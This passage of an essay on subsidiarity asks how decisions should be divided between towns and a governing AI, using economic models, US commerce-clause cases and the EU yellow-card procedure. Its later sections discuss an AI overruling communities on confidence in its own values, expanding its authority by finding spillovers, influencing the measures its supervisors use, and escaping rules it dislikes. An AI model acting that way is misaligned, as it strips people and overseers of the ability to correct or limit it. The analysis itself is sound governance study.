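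The top tier could prevent the race by auctioning the island and sharing the proceeds, or by giving every town an equal share that it could sell. An auction would tend to favour rich towns, and equal shares per town would favour people in small ones. The spillover rule assigns the choice to the top tier but doesn't settle which method is right. It also implies that idealized values should decide, which seems less natural here than for a dangerous virus, which wiser people would all want to avoid. Dividing an island is an ordinary conflict between people who each want more of it, and it is hard to see why their current preferences should count for nothing. The rule could be modified so that the AI forbids the race and any grossly unfair division, and representatives of everyone concerned choose among the remaining methods.

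Archipelago depends on new groups being able to found communities, and the first generation could prevent this by claiming all the land. So the top tier would need to reserve some resources for people who haven't yet decided how they want to live or haven't been born.

### One AI or several

So far, the top tier has been a single AI that also helps every community below it. Alder and Birch could instead each have their own AI, with a third that looked after only the river. Rost examines a single AI because it is the simplest case, but he suspects that any workable design would need several that could check one another.

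If each town has its own AI, the AIs needn't all fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 towns and an AI has a 1% chance each year of going badly wrong. The expected number of towns in trouble is 10 a year whether the towns share one AI or have separate ones. But a shared AI would fail everywhere at once, leaving nothing to repair the damage, while separate AIs would leave about 990 towns able to help the others. This advantage disappears if the towns all use copies of the same model, because the copies would probably share their faults.

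Separate AIs would also give each side an advocate in a dispute. If Alder and Birch disagree about the summer concerts, a single AI has to advise both towns and then judge between them. With separate AIs, the towns could bargain. The concerts are worth 20 to Alder after costs and do 40 of harm to Birch, so Birch's AI could offer Alder 30 to cancel them, and both towns would be 10 better off. Birch might reasonably object to paying for quiet, and someone above both towns has to decide whether Alder starts with a right to make noise or Birch with a right to quiet. Bargaining also works worse when a hundred towns are harmed, since each has a reason to let the others pay.

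The biggest danger of separate AIs is that they might not stay equal. A town that removed the limits on its AI could gain an advantage over towns that kept theirs, and might use it to take over its neighbours. Preventing invasions, Nozick's first job for the centre, would then require a central power stronger than any town's AI. So a world of local AIs still needs a powerful centre, unless the AIs can reliably band together against an aggressor or defence turns out to be much easier than attack. The centre may be able to do less, though, because the towns would no longer depend on it for advice or everyday services.

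The top tier could consist of several AIs that had to agree before taking a decision away from a community. Suppose there are three, and each would wrongly approve an unnecessary takeover 10% of the time and rightly approve a necessary one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three must agree, they approve only 0.1% of unnecessary takeovers, but also only about 73% of necessary ones. If two are enough, the figures are 2.8% and 97.2%. Unanimity would suit proposals to move a power up permanently, where a mistake is hard to undo and delay usually does little harm. Two out of three would be better for a disease outbreak, with the power returning to the community after a fixed time unless all three agreed to extend it.

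## Is there still a case for local choice if the AI knows what everyone wants?

Economists who defend local government usually assume that the central government is ignorant, clumsy or self-interested. An AI that knew what everyone wanted and meant well would be none of these. Oates's theorem gives little support for local choice under such an AI, because it assumes that a central authority must treat every unit alike. It also assumes that what local people demand is a good measure of how well off they are, and an AI that acts on idealized values would reject that too.

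### A centre that can tailor

The economist Albert Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, complains that Oates made central uniformity true by definition. Oates treated a central government that copied every local choice as equivalent to a federal system, so a central government that tailored its policies to each place could never count as an alternative to local choice. Breton also gives counterexamples. Canada's federal government sets different fishing policies for different stocks and pursues different objectives on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Central governments in countries such as France let an official in each district adapt national policy to local conditions.

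Breton adds that people may want uniformity where it exists. Citizens probably prefer to have the same right to a passport everywhere. Canada bans capital punishment nationwide while American states decide for themselves, but that doesn't show that anyone is forcing uniformity on Canadians.

Oates defended local choice by arguing that central agencies don't know what each place wants and face political pressure to treat places equally. The AI in this section knows what each place wants. It may still face political pressure, since Birch might complain about Alder's bigger park, but an AI that doesn't need to win elections could explain its reasons and carry on.

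Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, points out that a government can vary its policies from place to place without giving places the power to choose their own, though people call both decentralization. He adds that even Tiebout's argument about voting with one's feet works without local power. A central planner could offer a different mix of taxes and services in each town and learn what people want from where they move.

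In the logarithmic two-town example, a tailoring centre is the "best tailored plan" in the earlier table. With no spillover, it builds exactly what the towns would build, so the two arrangements tie. With any spillover, it does better than local choice, by 0.047 when a tenth of the benefit comes from the other town's parks, 0.192 when a fifth does, and 0.443 when three tenths do. Local choice therefore no longer wins at any level of spillover.

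The AI's knowledge of what everyone wants can also improve local choice. Matching grants can lead the towns to choose the best plan themselves, as long as whoever sets the grants knows both towns' valuations and the size of the spillover, as the AI would. So if the AI uses its information to set the grants, local choice does as well as central decision-making at every level of spillover.

If the AI and the towns would decide equally well, there is no reason to move a decision up or down. Subsidiarity's burden of proof would leave it with the towns, and the AI would have to show an advantage that grants couldn't deliver before taking it over.

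### Where the knowledge ends up

The case against central planning has long rested on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nobody could gather all the knowledge needed for good economic decisions in one place, because much of it was local, fleeting or hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument when AI can collect and use such knowledge.

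The model describes a firm in which headquarters and local managers each invest effort, and whoever owns the assets, such as the ovens in a chain of cafés, has a stronger reason to invest. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, it is better for her to own the ovens, because headquarters gains nothing from owning them without her. If AI can turn that knowledge into data, headquarters can have both the knowledge and the ovens.

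Headquarters also needs to be able to process what it receives. Let $N$ be the number of managers and $K$ the number of local businesses that headquarters can keep track of. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and $\alpha$ the share of that return that a manager could get alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

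$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With eleven cafés and $\alpha$ equal to one half, if headquarters can keep track of only two cafés, central control is worthwhile only when coordination multiplies the return on effort by more than 8.8. If headquarters can keep track of all eleven, a factor of 1.6 is enough. Better AI therefore makes central control worthwhile in many more cases.

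When $\lambda$ is 1, coordination adds nothing and the condition is never met. This roughly matches the spillover rule, since there is nothing to gain from coordinating a decision that affects nobody else. The match is imperfect because central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

Some of their evidence comes from the 1980s, when the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan. This is good evidence about where a profit-seeking company puts its decisions, but the people of Alder don't work for the AI the way a shop manager works for headquarters.

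In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move outward. In a café chain, staff at headquarters often know about marketing and supply chains while the local café follows a manual. AI could give a café owner that expertise without the chain. He adds that one person with AI might do the work of a whole department, and that AI may spread quickly. All three points apply to towns. Alder's council could get expert help with drainage, school finance and contract law for almost nothing, which would remove the old complaint that small places lack the skill to run themselves. Goldfarb warns that dangerous abilities would spread too, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

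Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could favor either local or central control, but expect it to favor central control wherever local assets depend heavily on one another. One of the limits they list is that people's preferences are themselves a kind of knowledge, and machines may never learn unusual ones perfectly. They expect such limits to matter less as AI improves. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, but thinks that even benign centralization would have economic and political drawbacks.

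These arguments concern who can make good decisions by a given standard. Even if they all favor the AI, and it knows Alder's tastes better than the council does, it still needs a standard for judging decisions.

### Which tastes count?

In the theorem, a town's demand for parks determines what the town will build and measures how good the result is. An AI that acts on idealized values uses demand only to determine what the town will build.

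Suppose again that there are no spillovers, and that Alder values parks at 3 and Birch at 1. The AI correctly works out that both towns would value parks at 2 if their residents were better informed. Perhaps Alder's residents overrate big lawns and Birch's have never had a decent park. The AI's best plan is then two acres in each town. The table shows how this plan, the towns' own choice and a compromise score by the residents' current tastes and by their better-informed ones.

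| Acres in Alder and Birch | Welfare by current tastes | Welfare by idealized tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, the towns' choice | −0.704 | −1.803 |
| 2.5 and 1.5, halfway | −0.846 | −1.356 |
| 2 and 2, the AI's plan | −1.227 | −1.227 |

The towns' own choice is 0.575 worse than the AI's plan when judged by idealized tastes. The AI's plan is 0.523 worse when judged by current tastes, and both towns lose from it, Alder by 0.216 and Birch by 0.307. The AI can't settle the matter just because 0.575 is bigger than 0.523, since that would assume that both measures count equally, which is part of the dispute.

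The theorem gives no reason to prefer one column over the other. No arrangement does better than local choice when judged by current tastes. The theorem doesn't apply if idealized tastes are the measure, because it requires each local government to pick the efficient amount for its residents, and neither government does so by that measure.

The AI also chose a uniform plan, though it was free to treat the towns differently, because it believes that wiser people would agree. If idealized tastes converge like this on many subjects, even a perfectly flexible AI could produce the kind of uniformity that Oates feared from a clumsy ministry.

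Halfway between the plans, the loss on each measure is only about a quarter of what it is at the opposite extreme. That makes compromise attractive, because small moves away from either ideal cause little loss. But someone has to choose how far to go, and if the AI chooses, it takes the towns' wishes into account without giving them a protected domain.

The AI could also get its way without formally overruling anybody. If it charged Alder 1.5 and Birch 0.5 for an acre that costs 1, both councils would freely choose two acres. The AI would then be using the grants that made local choice so attractive to carry out its own plan. A protected domain therefore has to limit the AI's reasons for changing prices as well as forbid it to give orders. For example, the AI could charge Alder for harm to Birch, but not for having preferences the AI considers poor.

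### Who keeps the centre honest?

One old reason for local choice, which doesn't depend on tastes, is that politicians may not try very hard, and voters can more easily punish a government that serves only them.

Seabright models this. Governments choose how much effort to make, where effort means any sacrifice of their own wishes for the public's. Voters can't see that effort, only how well off they end up, which also depends on luck. No court could establish whether voters are better off, so a constitution can't directly reward or punish a government for it. Voters can only decide whether to re-elect the government.

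A local government loses office if its town is dissatisfied, but a central government survives if enough towns are satisfied, so one town's opinion matters only when the others are evenly divided. Seabright defines the loss of accountability from centralization as the fall in the probability that a town's welfare decides the election. Suppose a central government needs the support of three out of five towns, and each town is equally likely to be satisfied or not, independently of the others. A given town is decisive when exactly two of the other four are satisfied, which happens 37.5% of the time. With 101 towns and a simple majority, it happens about 8% of the time. Leaving spillovers aside, a politician would then have to value keeping central office more than twelve times as much as keeping local office to make the same effort.

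In Seabright's argument, this loss occurs even if every town wants the same thing and the centre is flexible. Like Oates, he finds that large spillovers strengthen the case for centralization, because a central government gains votes by dealing with them.

Seabright's accountability argument is strong when applied to politicians, but much of it doesn't apply to a well-meaning AI. The AI doesn't find effort unpleasant or need the threat of losing office to make it work for Alder. Seabright notes that the accountability problem would vanish if outsiders could verify each town's welfare, because a constitution could then tie rewards and penalties to it. An AI might make that verification possible.

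Two parts of the case for local choice remain. First, if the AI both measures welfare and reports on its own success, no outsider has verified the results, and an AI that only appeared to mean well would also report success. Second, people can judge their government partly by comparing it with neighboring ones. Breton, who thinks competition between governments is the main reason to decentralize, describes a mechanism he credits to the economist Pierre Salmon, in which voters compare their roads and schools with those elsewhere, opposition parties use the comparison, and governments respond. If one AI ran every town, residents would have nothing independent to compare it with.

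Seabright also suggests a way to assign powers when nobody can verify what is good for people. The European Union has decided whether it or a member state reviews a merger by looking at the share of the companies' sales made outside their home country, which is easier to check than whether the merger is beneficial. An AI-run order could assign decisions about parks in a similar way, by counting Birch's walkers rather than arguing about whether Alder's residents would be better off with wildflowers.

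### Sharing the bill

Even a centre that can tailor its policies may do so badly if people fight over its decisions. The two-town example is based on the model in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Besley and Coate 2003), which treats this conflict as the main drawback of centralization. When towns share the cost of local spending, each benefits from more spending at home and less elsewhere. If locally elected representatives decide the spending together, they bring the conflict into the legislature.

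In the example, suppose the towns split every bill evenly, a fifth of each town's benefit comes from the other's parks, and Alder's representatives control the legislature. Alder pays half the price of any acre, so they build 4.8 acres in Alder and 1.2 in Birch. Total welfare is −1.67, compared with −1.24 if each town had chosen and paid for its own parks.

Goodwill among the representatives doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is no spillover and the legislature does what is best for both towns, judged by the tastes of the people they send to it. Alder's voters pay only half the cost of their own park, so they gain by electing someone who likes parks twice as much as they do. Birch's voters do the same. Alder ends up with a six-acre park and Birch with a two-acre one, and welfare is −1.93, which is lower than under uniform provision.

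This reason for local choice doesn't apply within a single AI that knows people's real tastes, because enthusiastic representatives couldn't mislead it and it has no legislature for them to fight in. It still applies to whatever body instructs the AI. If a council of towns voted on how the AI spent a common fund, Alder would have good reason to send its keenest gardener. An AI that relied on what people told it would have the same problem, since residents could exaggerate their wants directly, without electing anyone.

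The simplest remedy is for each town to pay for its own parks, apart from the grants that correct for spillovers. That keeps one advantage of local choice even when an AI does the building.

### Trying things out

A well-meaning AI that knew everybody's preferences might still not know what works. Garzarelli argues in *Cognition, Incentives, and Public Governance* that recent theories of federalism have concentrated on restraining self-interested officials and neglected learning. The idea that small governments can learn by trial and error is old. James Bryce wrote in 1888 that an American state could try a law that would be too risky for a whole country, and that other states could learn from the result. In a 1932 dissent, the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state could "serve as a laboratory" without endangering the rest of the country.

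But towns left to themselves will probably run too few trials. Suppose Alder could try a new way of preventing floods at a cost of 10. It has an even chance of working, and if it does, ten towns, including Alder, will each gain 4. The expected gain is 20 for the ten towns together but only 2 for Alder, so Alder won't pay 10 for the trial. A grant covering 90% of the cost would leave Alder paying 1.

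Garzarelli also compares grants to contracts that leave some terms open, and argues that a vague grant can encourage people to look for methods nobody had thought of. For example, a community given a grant to reduce flooding, rather than specifically to build a wall, might choose a wall, a marsh or a better way of warning people.

None of this requires Alder to have the final say. The AI could choose the towns for each trial at random, which would give clearer results than waiting for volunteers, and it would take into account what all ten towns learned. For ordinary questions about what works, this argument is rather weak if the AI can run good experiments.

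The case for local choice is stronger where the AI wouldn't run the trial itself. If Alder builds its football pitch and its residents turn out to be much happier than the AI predicted, everybody learns something about the AI's predictions and about what the residents value. An AI choosing its own trials would tend to test questions it considered open. A capable AI would seldom be surprised, so this benefit would usually be small, but it would be largest where the AI was confidently wrong.

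### An AI with mistaken values

A well-meaning AI can still be mistaken about what is good for people. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate decisions to an agent that may know more than they do but have different goals.

Herrmann and colleagues begin with complete delegation, where a person would let the agent decide any problem. If the two share the same values, this makes sense only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Roughly, whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect that too. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it as well. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect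 alignment and doubt that people will often meet such conditions in practice.

The town of Alder still wants a football pitch after learning that the AI favors wildflowers and why. If the AI would plant wildflowers anyway, that one disagreement is enough to show that Alder shouldn't let it make every decision.

The result, however, takes the person's own preferences as the standard. Someone who believes in idealized values would reply that a wiser Alder should do the delegating, and that this Alder might agree with the AI about everything. So the theorem shows that anyone who measures welfare by current preferences has good reason to refuse complete delegation to an AI that doesn't, but it doesn't show that current preferences are the right measure.

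Partial delegation is much easier to justify. In one of their examples, which isolates the value of having more options, Alice can choose among three boxes with uncertain contents. Bob has the same values and beliefs but can also reach two better boxes. If each person is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps a fee of 1.

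Better information alone may not be enough to justify deciding for someone else. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, Alice does best by always opening it, which brings her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the values, but he is also biased: half the time he is too eager to open the box, and half the time he is too reluctant. Averaged over the twelve possible cases, Alice would get about 1.92 if he decided for her, which is less than she gets by deciding for herself with less information.

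For an AI-run order, this suggests giving the top tier decisions where it can do something no town could, such as watching every laboratory for dangerous germs. With parks, by contrast, the AI's main advantage is information, which it can give to Alder as advice. Herrmann and colleagues assume perfectly rational agents, which neither people nor present AI systems are, but they argue that full delegation would be riskier with real systems because those are harder to understand.

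A simple expected-value calculation seems to favour letting the AI overrule the towns. If it is right that idealized tastes are (2, 2), overruling them gains 0.575. If it is wrong, current tastes are the right measure and overruling them loses 0.523. It should therefore overrule them if it is more than about 48% sure. If a worse mistake were possible, such as giving Alder one acre and Birch three, the loss would be about 2.2 and the AI would need to be about 79% sure. A confident AI would be sure enough to overrule the towns in either case.

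An AI with mistaken values would probably be confident in them, so its confidence is a poor safeguard. A protected domain guards against this error only if it binds the AI no matter how confident the AI is, which means it will also stop an AI that is right. Protection against mistaken values is still the most convincing practical reason for local choice, and it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting bad intentions. This reason would lose its force only if people could check the AI's values independently and correctly found nothing wrong.

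### The worth of deciding

Suppose the AI means well, its idealized values are accurate, and everyone knows it. Accountability, avoiding legislative quarrels and protection against error would then give Alder no reason to keep control of its parks, and local trials would give it very little reason.

The value of self-government could still justify local choice, even if the AI knew what everyone wanted. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that people may still want humans in charge of certain things, such as sentencing criminals or coaching a team, even where AI could do them equally well, and they mention legitimacy and dignity as reasons. People may feel the same about running their town. Nobody has measured how strongly they would feel this in an AI-run order, and residents who say they want to decide often don't attend local meetings.

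If people value deciding for themselves, a fair calculation has to include that. In the park example, the AI's plan is better by 0.575 according to idealized tastes for parks. If deciding for themselves were worth more than 0.575 to the two towns together, and wiser residents would still feel this way, the AI should let them decide by its own standard.

Those who think no reason for local choice survives have a good reply. They argue that people built local governments because central ones were ignorant, lazy or dangerous, and valued self-government for its results. Once the centre has none of these faults, attachment to self-government is either a habit or one of people's idealized values, which the AI will find and act on, so nobody needs a separate rule. They add that a protected domain makes people worse off by a standard those people would accept if they knew more. Losing 0.575 on a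 park is trivial, but a similar loss on every school, street and clinic for a century is not.

The calculation could easily come out in the towns' favour, but Alder would then run its parks only because the AI had concluded that wiser residents would want to, and the AI could later reverse that conclusion. This will be unsatisfactory to someone who thinks the residents have a right to decide, but not to someone who thinks only results matter, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle their disagreement.

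A second answer doesn't require belief in such a right. Idealized values depend on what people would come to want as they learned and grew, and people learn partly by making decisions and living with them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralizing economic power can weaken the incentive to invest in skills. The same may be true of civic skills. If the AI settled everything for Alder, its residents would have little reason to find out what parks are for, and they would not become the wiser people whose wishes the AI had predicted and was carrying out. Advocates of the AI could reply that it might teach residents in other ways, or leave them a few decisions for practice.

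Alder's residents might also grow wiser in more than one way. Suppose they would value parks at 2 after one kind of reflection and at 4 after another, equally good kind. An AI that weighted the two equally would build three acres, as the town would have done anyway. To overrule the town, the AI would need a reason to favour one valuation over the other.

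## Who decides how far an effect reaches?

A protected domain would stop the AI from taking over Alder's park on the grounds that it disliked football pitches, but not on the grounds that the pitch affected Birch. Under the spillover rule, the edge of the domain depends on how those effects are measured, so whoever does the measuring has a great deal of power over what stays inside.

### One pitch, six borders

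To measure a decision's scope, someone has to trace its consequences, compare them with a baseline, set a threshold for how large an effect must be to count, and put a value on each effect. The baseline is the situation against which a change counts as a gain or a loss.

Suppose Alder wants to water its pitch with groundwater that Birch, Cedar and Elm also use. All figures are yearly. The pump would lower the water in Birch's wells by 20 centimetres, and the extra pumping would cost Birch 12 in electricity. Cedar's pond would shrink a little in August. Elm is on the coast. The water in its wells would fall by a millimetre, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that seawater would seep in and do 50,000 of damage.

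A reasonable official might consider only effects that travel through groundwater, compare the result with today, go by the most likely outcome, use market prices and ignore any loss below 10. Then only Birch's loss counts, so Alder and Birch decide together. The table shows what happens if the official changes these choices one at a time.

| What the official changes | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Alder and Birch |
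| Tracing: follows the water into the river it feeds, where anglers from Hazel lose 15 | Alder, Birch and Hazel |
| Baseline: compares with the years before Alder's brewery closed, when it pumped twice as much | Alder alone |
| Threshold: counts any effect at all | Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm |
| Threshold: counts expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, which is 50 for Elm | Alder, Birch and Elm |
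| Value: asks Cedar's residents what they would accept for the damage to their pond, and they say 25 | Alder, Birch and Cedar |

None of these choices is a mistake. An AI could help trace effects and estimate their probabilities, since the official may never have heard of the danger to Elm. But no amount of information can settle whether Birch is entitled to the water level it has enjoyed since the brewery closed. If any effect at all counts, better instruments make the problem worse, because an AI that could detect a change of a thousandth of a millimetre would find that nearly everything affects nearly everyone. Counting only material effects avoids this, but it misses small harms that add up when a hundred towns each install a pump. Expected harm is the best of the three tests in principle because it includes Elm's risk, which is a bigger expected loss than Birch's electricity, though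 it becomes awkward when there is a tiny chance of catastrophe.

When a new bakery in Alder pushes down the price of bread in Birch, Birch's customers gain what its baker loses, so economists dispute whether such a price change counts as a spillover. Philosophers also dispute whether distress at how other people live counts, because if it does, hardly any choice is private.

Prices make the threshold less important. If Alder pays 12 to Birch and 50 into an insurance fund for Elm, it can decide about the pump by itself, and nobody needs to judge whether a loss of 9 is big enough for a vote. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the values.

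### Measuring with a stake in the answer

In an AI-run order, the top tier would have the best instruments, so it would probably measure how far effects reach. It would gain authority over a decision whenever it found that the effects reached beyond every smaller unit. Even an AI that didn't want power would have a well-meant reason to settle doubtful cases in its own favour if it believed it would choose better than the people below it.

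Honest measurements can produce the same result. Suppose a town's decision moves to the top tier if it does more than 10 units of harm to outsiders. The true harm is 8, and studies of it have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. A single study will put the harm above 10 about a quarter of the time. If the top tier orders a new study every year, and one high reading moves the decision up for good, the town will lose it within five years about 77% of the time. If the top tier has to average the same five studies, the figure is about 7%. So it matters a lot who can order another study and how earlier results are counted.

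Federal governments have long had to judge how far an effect reaches, and their power has grown or shrunk depending on the answer. American law on interstate commerce is probably the best-documented example.

### Wheat, guns and cannabis

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and leaves most other matters to the states. The Supreme Court also lets Congress regulate local activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, so federal power over a local activity depends on how far its effects reach.

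*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) concerned Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, and a federal programme that held up the price of wheat by limiting how much each farmer grew. Filburn's allotment for 1941 was 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23 and harvested 239 bushels too many. The government charged him 49 cents for each extra bushel, about $117 in all. He fed part of his crop to his own animals, ground some into flour and kept some for seed, and argued that wheat that never left the farm wasn't interstate commerce.

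The Court ruled unanimously against Filburn. The wheat he grew for himself replaced wheat he would otherwise have bought. His own effect on demand was trivial (239 bushels out of a national crop of more than 900 million), but many other farmers also grew wheat for their own use. The amount they used at home varied from year to year by more than 20% of average production.

Adding up small effects is sensible. One household's chimney does almost no harm, and regulators who judged chimneys one at a time would never act on smog. But the harm in Filburn's case was a lower price, and buyers of wheat gained what other farmers lost. The federal programme had also created much of the problem by raising the price to about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents, and homegrown wheat made that gap harder to maintain. Alder's health fund created a spillover from Fred's sausages in the same way.

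For more than fifty years after 1937, the Court found no federal law on private conduct to be beyond the commerce power, until *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Alfonso Lopez, a high-school student in San Antonio, had taken a handgun to school, which a 1990 federal law made a crime. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which spreads costs through insurance and discourages travel. It added that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers.

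The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that, on the government's reasoning, it was hard to think of anything Congress couldn't regulate. Having a gun near a school wasn't an economic activity, so the Court refused to add up the effects of everyone who did it. To accept the government's case, it would have had to "pile inference upon inference".

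Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the effects on the economy were real and large, and he was probably right, since bad schools surely cost a country a great deal. But the majority excluded this kind of causal chain however strong its links, because accepting it would have left no limit on Congress's power. In practice the limit was modest. Congress passed the law again, covering only guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which includes nearly all guns.

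Ten years later, in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court again added up the effects of many people's small acts. California allowed patients to use cannabis on a doctor's recommendation. Federal agents destroyed six plants that Diane Monson had grown for her own use, and she and another patient, Angel Raich, sued. The Court ruled against them six to three, relying on Filburn's case and reasoning that cannabis grown at home could enter the national market that Congress was trying to suppress.

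The Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that homegrown cannabis had a substantial effect on that market, not whether it actually did. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that the government had produced no evidence that patients growing their own made a noticeable difference. The size of the effect depended on whether one counted only medical users, as she did, or homegrown cannabis in general, as the majority did. She also complained that the ruling rewarded Congress for writing broad laws, since Congress can more easily regulate a local activity as part of a large scheme than on its own.

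Judges in these cases could overrule Congress and occasionally did. In 2012, a majority of justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. But judges mostly accepted Congress's account of how far effects reached, which made some sense because Congress could hold hearings and commission studies that a court could not. Judges would have much more reason to defer to an AI's account.

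### Europe's yellow cards

Since 2009, national parliaments in the European Union have been able to make the Commission review a draft law. A parliament objects by sending a *reasoned opinion*, which states why it believes the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), objections worth 18 of the 54 votes, or 14 for drafts on justice and policing, trigger a "yellow card". The Commission must then give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing the draft. A majority of the votes triggers an "orange card", after which the European Parliament or the member governments can reject the draft solely for breaching subsidiarity.

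The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts three yellow cards since 2009 and no orange ones:

- **2012, the right to strike.** The Commission withdrew its proposal without accepting that it breached subsidiarity. Rost cites two legal scholars, Fabbrini and Granat, who argue that the parliaments mostly objected to the content of the proposal and not to the level at which it was made.
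- **2013, a European public prosecutor.** The Commission kept its proposal. The governments couldn't agree unanimously, and in 2017 a group of 20 countries went ahead without the others.
- **2016, workers sent temporarily to another country.** Parliaments in eleven countries sent fourteen reasoned opinions. The Commission kept the proposal, which became law in 2018.

The procedure has stopped one proposal at most. The Court of Justice has ruled on two challenges that arose from it and found no breach in either. In 2024, the French National Assembly became the first parliamentary chamber to bring its own case to the Court on subsidiarity grounds, over a law on asylum. The case was still open in September 2025.

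Reasoned opinions fell from 84 in 2013 to 14 in 2024, and six of those 14 came from Sweden's parliament. A lack of yellow cards might mean that the Commission has learned to avoid proposals that would provoke them. The European Parliament, however, sees little evidence that reasoned opinions lead the Commission to change its drafts significantly, and it suggests that national parliaments lack time and find European lawmaking hard to follow.

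A conference of national parliamentary committees wants to lower the general threshold to a quarter of the votes. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes this. The lower threshold would have made no difference lately. The most disputed proposal in 2024, on how to calculate the taxable profits of large companies, drew objections worth six votes. According to figures from IPEX, the platform that European parliaments use to share documents, no proposal in 2025 drew more than two reasoned opinions, worth at most four votes. Yet The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* reports that parliaments sent the Commission 453 opinions of all kinds that year, up from 252 in 2024. They seem to prefer arguing about a law's content to arguing about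 who should make it.

The Commission does much of the measuring itself. To justify common rules on information services for river traffic, it pointed out that more than 75% of inland shipping in the Union crosses a border. Sweden's parliament still objected. The figure is a good reason for some common rules, but it is an average, and a country whose boats rarely leave its waters could fairly say that the figure proves little about its own traffic.

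An outside body can still check whether whoever measures an effect has done the work. In 2024, the Court of Justice struck down a rule that made lorries on international routes return to their company's home country every eight weeks. Lawmakers had added the rule during negotiations and couldn't show the data behind it, so the judges didn't need to decide whether it was a good rule. The case concerned proportionality, the requirement that a law go no further than necessary, but a court could treat claims about spillovers in the same way. This check would catch a careless legislature more easily than an AI, which could quickly produce large amounts of data on any subject.

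### A test the AI always passes

Rost applies a stricter version of subsidiarity to an AI with a limited role in government. A task may move to a higher level only if lower levels have demonstrably failed to handle it, and only as far as that failure justifies. He argues that an AI more capable than any human institution would trivially meet the first condition for an ever wider range of problems.

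People judge whether a town can cope by what they expect of it. Suppose a town called Alder loses one person to floods every ten years, and everybody considers that a decent record. Then an AI shows that it could bring the number to zero. Alder has not become worse at preventing flood deaths, but its record now looks like a failure. The same could happen with its schools, clinics and road repairs.

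The argument is weaker if people fix the standard beforehand, since a town that meets it keeps the decision even if the AI would do better. Rost's point then becomes a political one, that people who could see what the AI would achieve might soon change the standard.

The spillover rule avoids this test, but a very capable AI could still claim decisions by finding effects that nobody had noticed. Some of these effects will be real and important, like the seawater in Elm's wells, so the towns can't ignore all such findings.

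Rost proposes a remedy for each of the three ways the AI's role could grow, though he does not work out the details. He proposes constitutional rigidity to make it hard for lower governments to lawfully hand over one task after another. If a town has a 10% chance each year of voting to give up a certain power, and never gets it back, there is an 88% chance that it will have lost the power within twenty years. Making the vote harder to pass lowers the yearly chance. Making the power return automatically unless the town renews the transfer probably does more, although a town that is happy with the AI will keep renewing.

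Rost wants emergency protocols written in advance, like the rules of the Roman dictatorship. A dictator had full authority for up to six months but could not alter the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over his fellow Romans, they expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he hadn't. He also notes that emergency powers in the twentieth century tended to last longer than the emergencies. A protocol for an AI would have to specify who declares the emergency, which is hard if only the AI can tell that a new disease is spreading. An expiry date is more robust because nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed.

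For policy areas that overlap, he proposes that an independent body rule on where the AI's authority ends. The American cases bear most directly on this remedy, and they are not encouraging. Rost explains why expert bodies such as central banks are easier to supervise than an AI. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. An AI might understand the figures so much better than its supervisors that it could foresee and influence the numbers they used to judge it.

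Adjudicators could cope better if they didn't have to follow the AI's reasoning. They could rely on things that are easy to count, such as Birch's walkers. They could refuse to move a decision until the town's own AI, built by someone else, had tried to find fault with the evidence. Or they could exclude some kinds of effect altogether, as the Court did in Lopez's case. For example, an order might never count effects that work only through prices, or through children's productivity thirty years later. Such a limit would ignore some real harms, but the AI couldn't argue its way around it.

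### Can the remedies bind it?

All of these remedies are rules, and Rost accepts that an AI of this kind might be able to break them. He writes that limits on the AI's scope must hold even when it can show that exceeding them would be beneficial, and that this leads back to *corrigibility*, or accepting correction and shutdown. The AI might accept limits because it values them, but making sure that it does is the original alignment problem. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that with a system this capable. It might be too weak to escape, but then it isn't the AI he set out to discuss. He leaves open whether an AI could conclude that it should accept limits because it would govern better if people trusted it.

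Rost's view that better institutions might still contain the AI's role seems right only if somebody has already solved corrigibility, because a boundary court's ruling would not constrain an AI that is unwilling to be bound by it.

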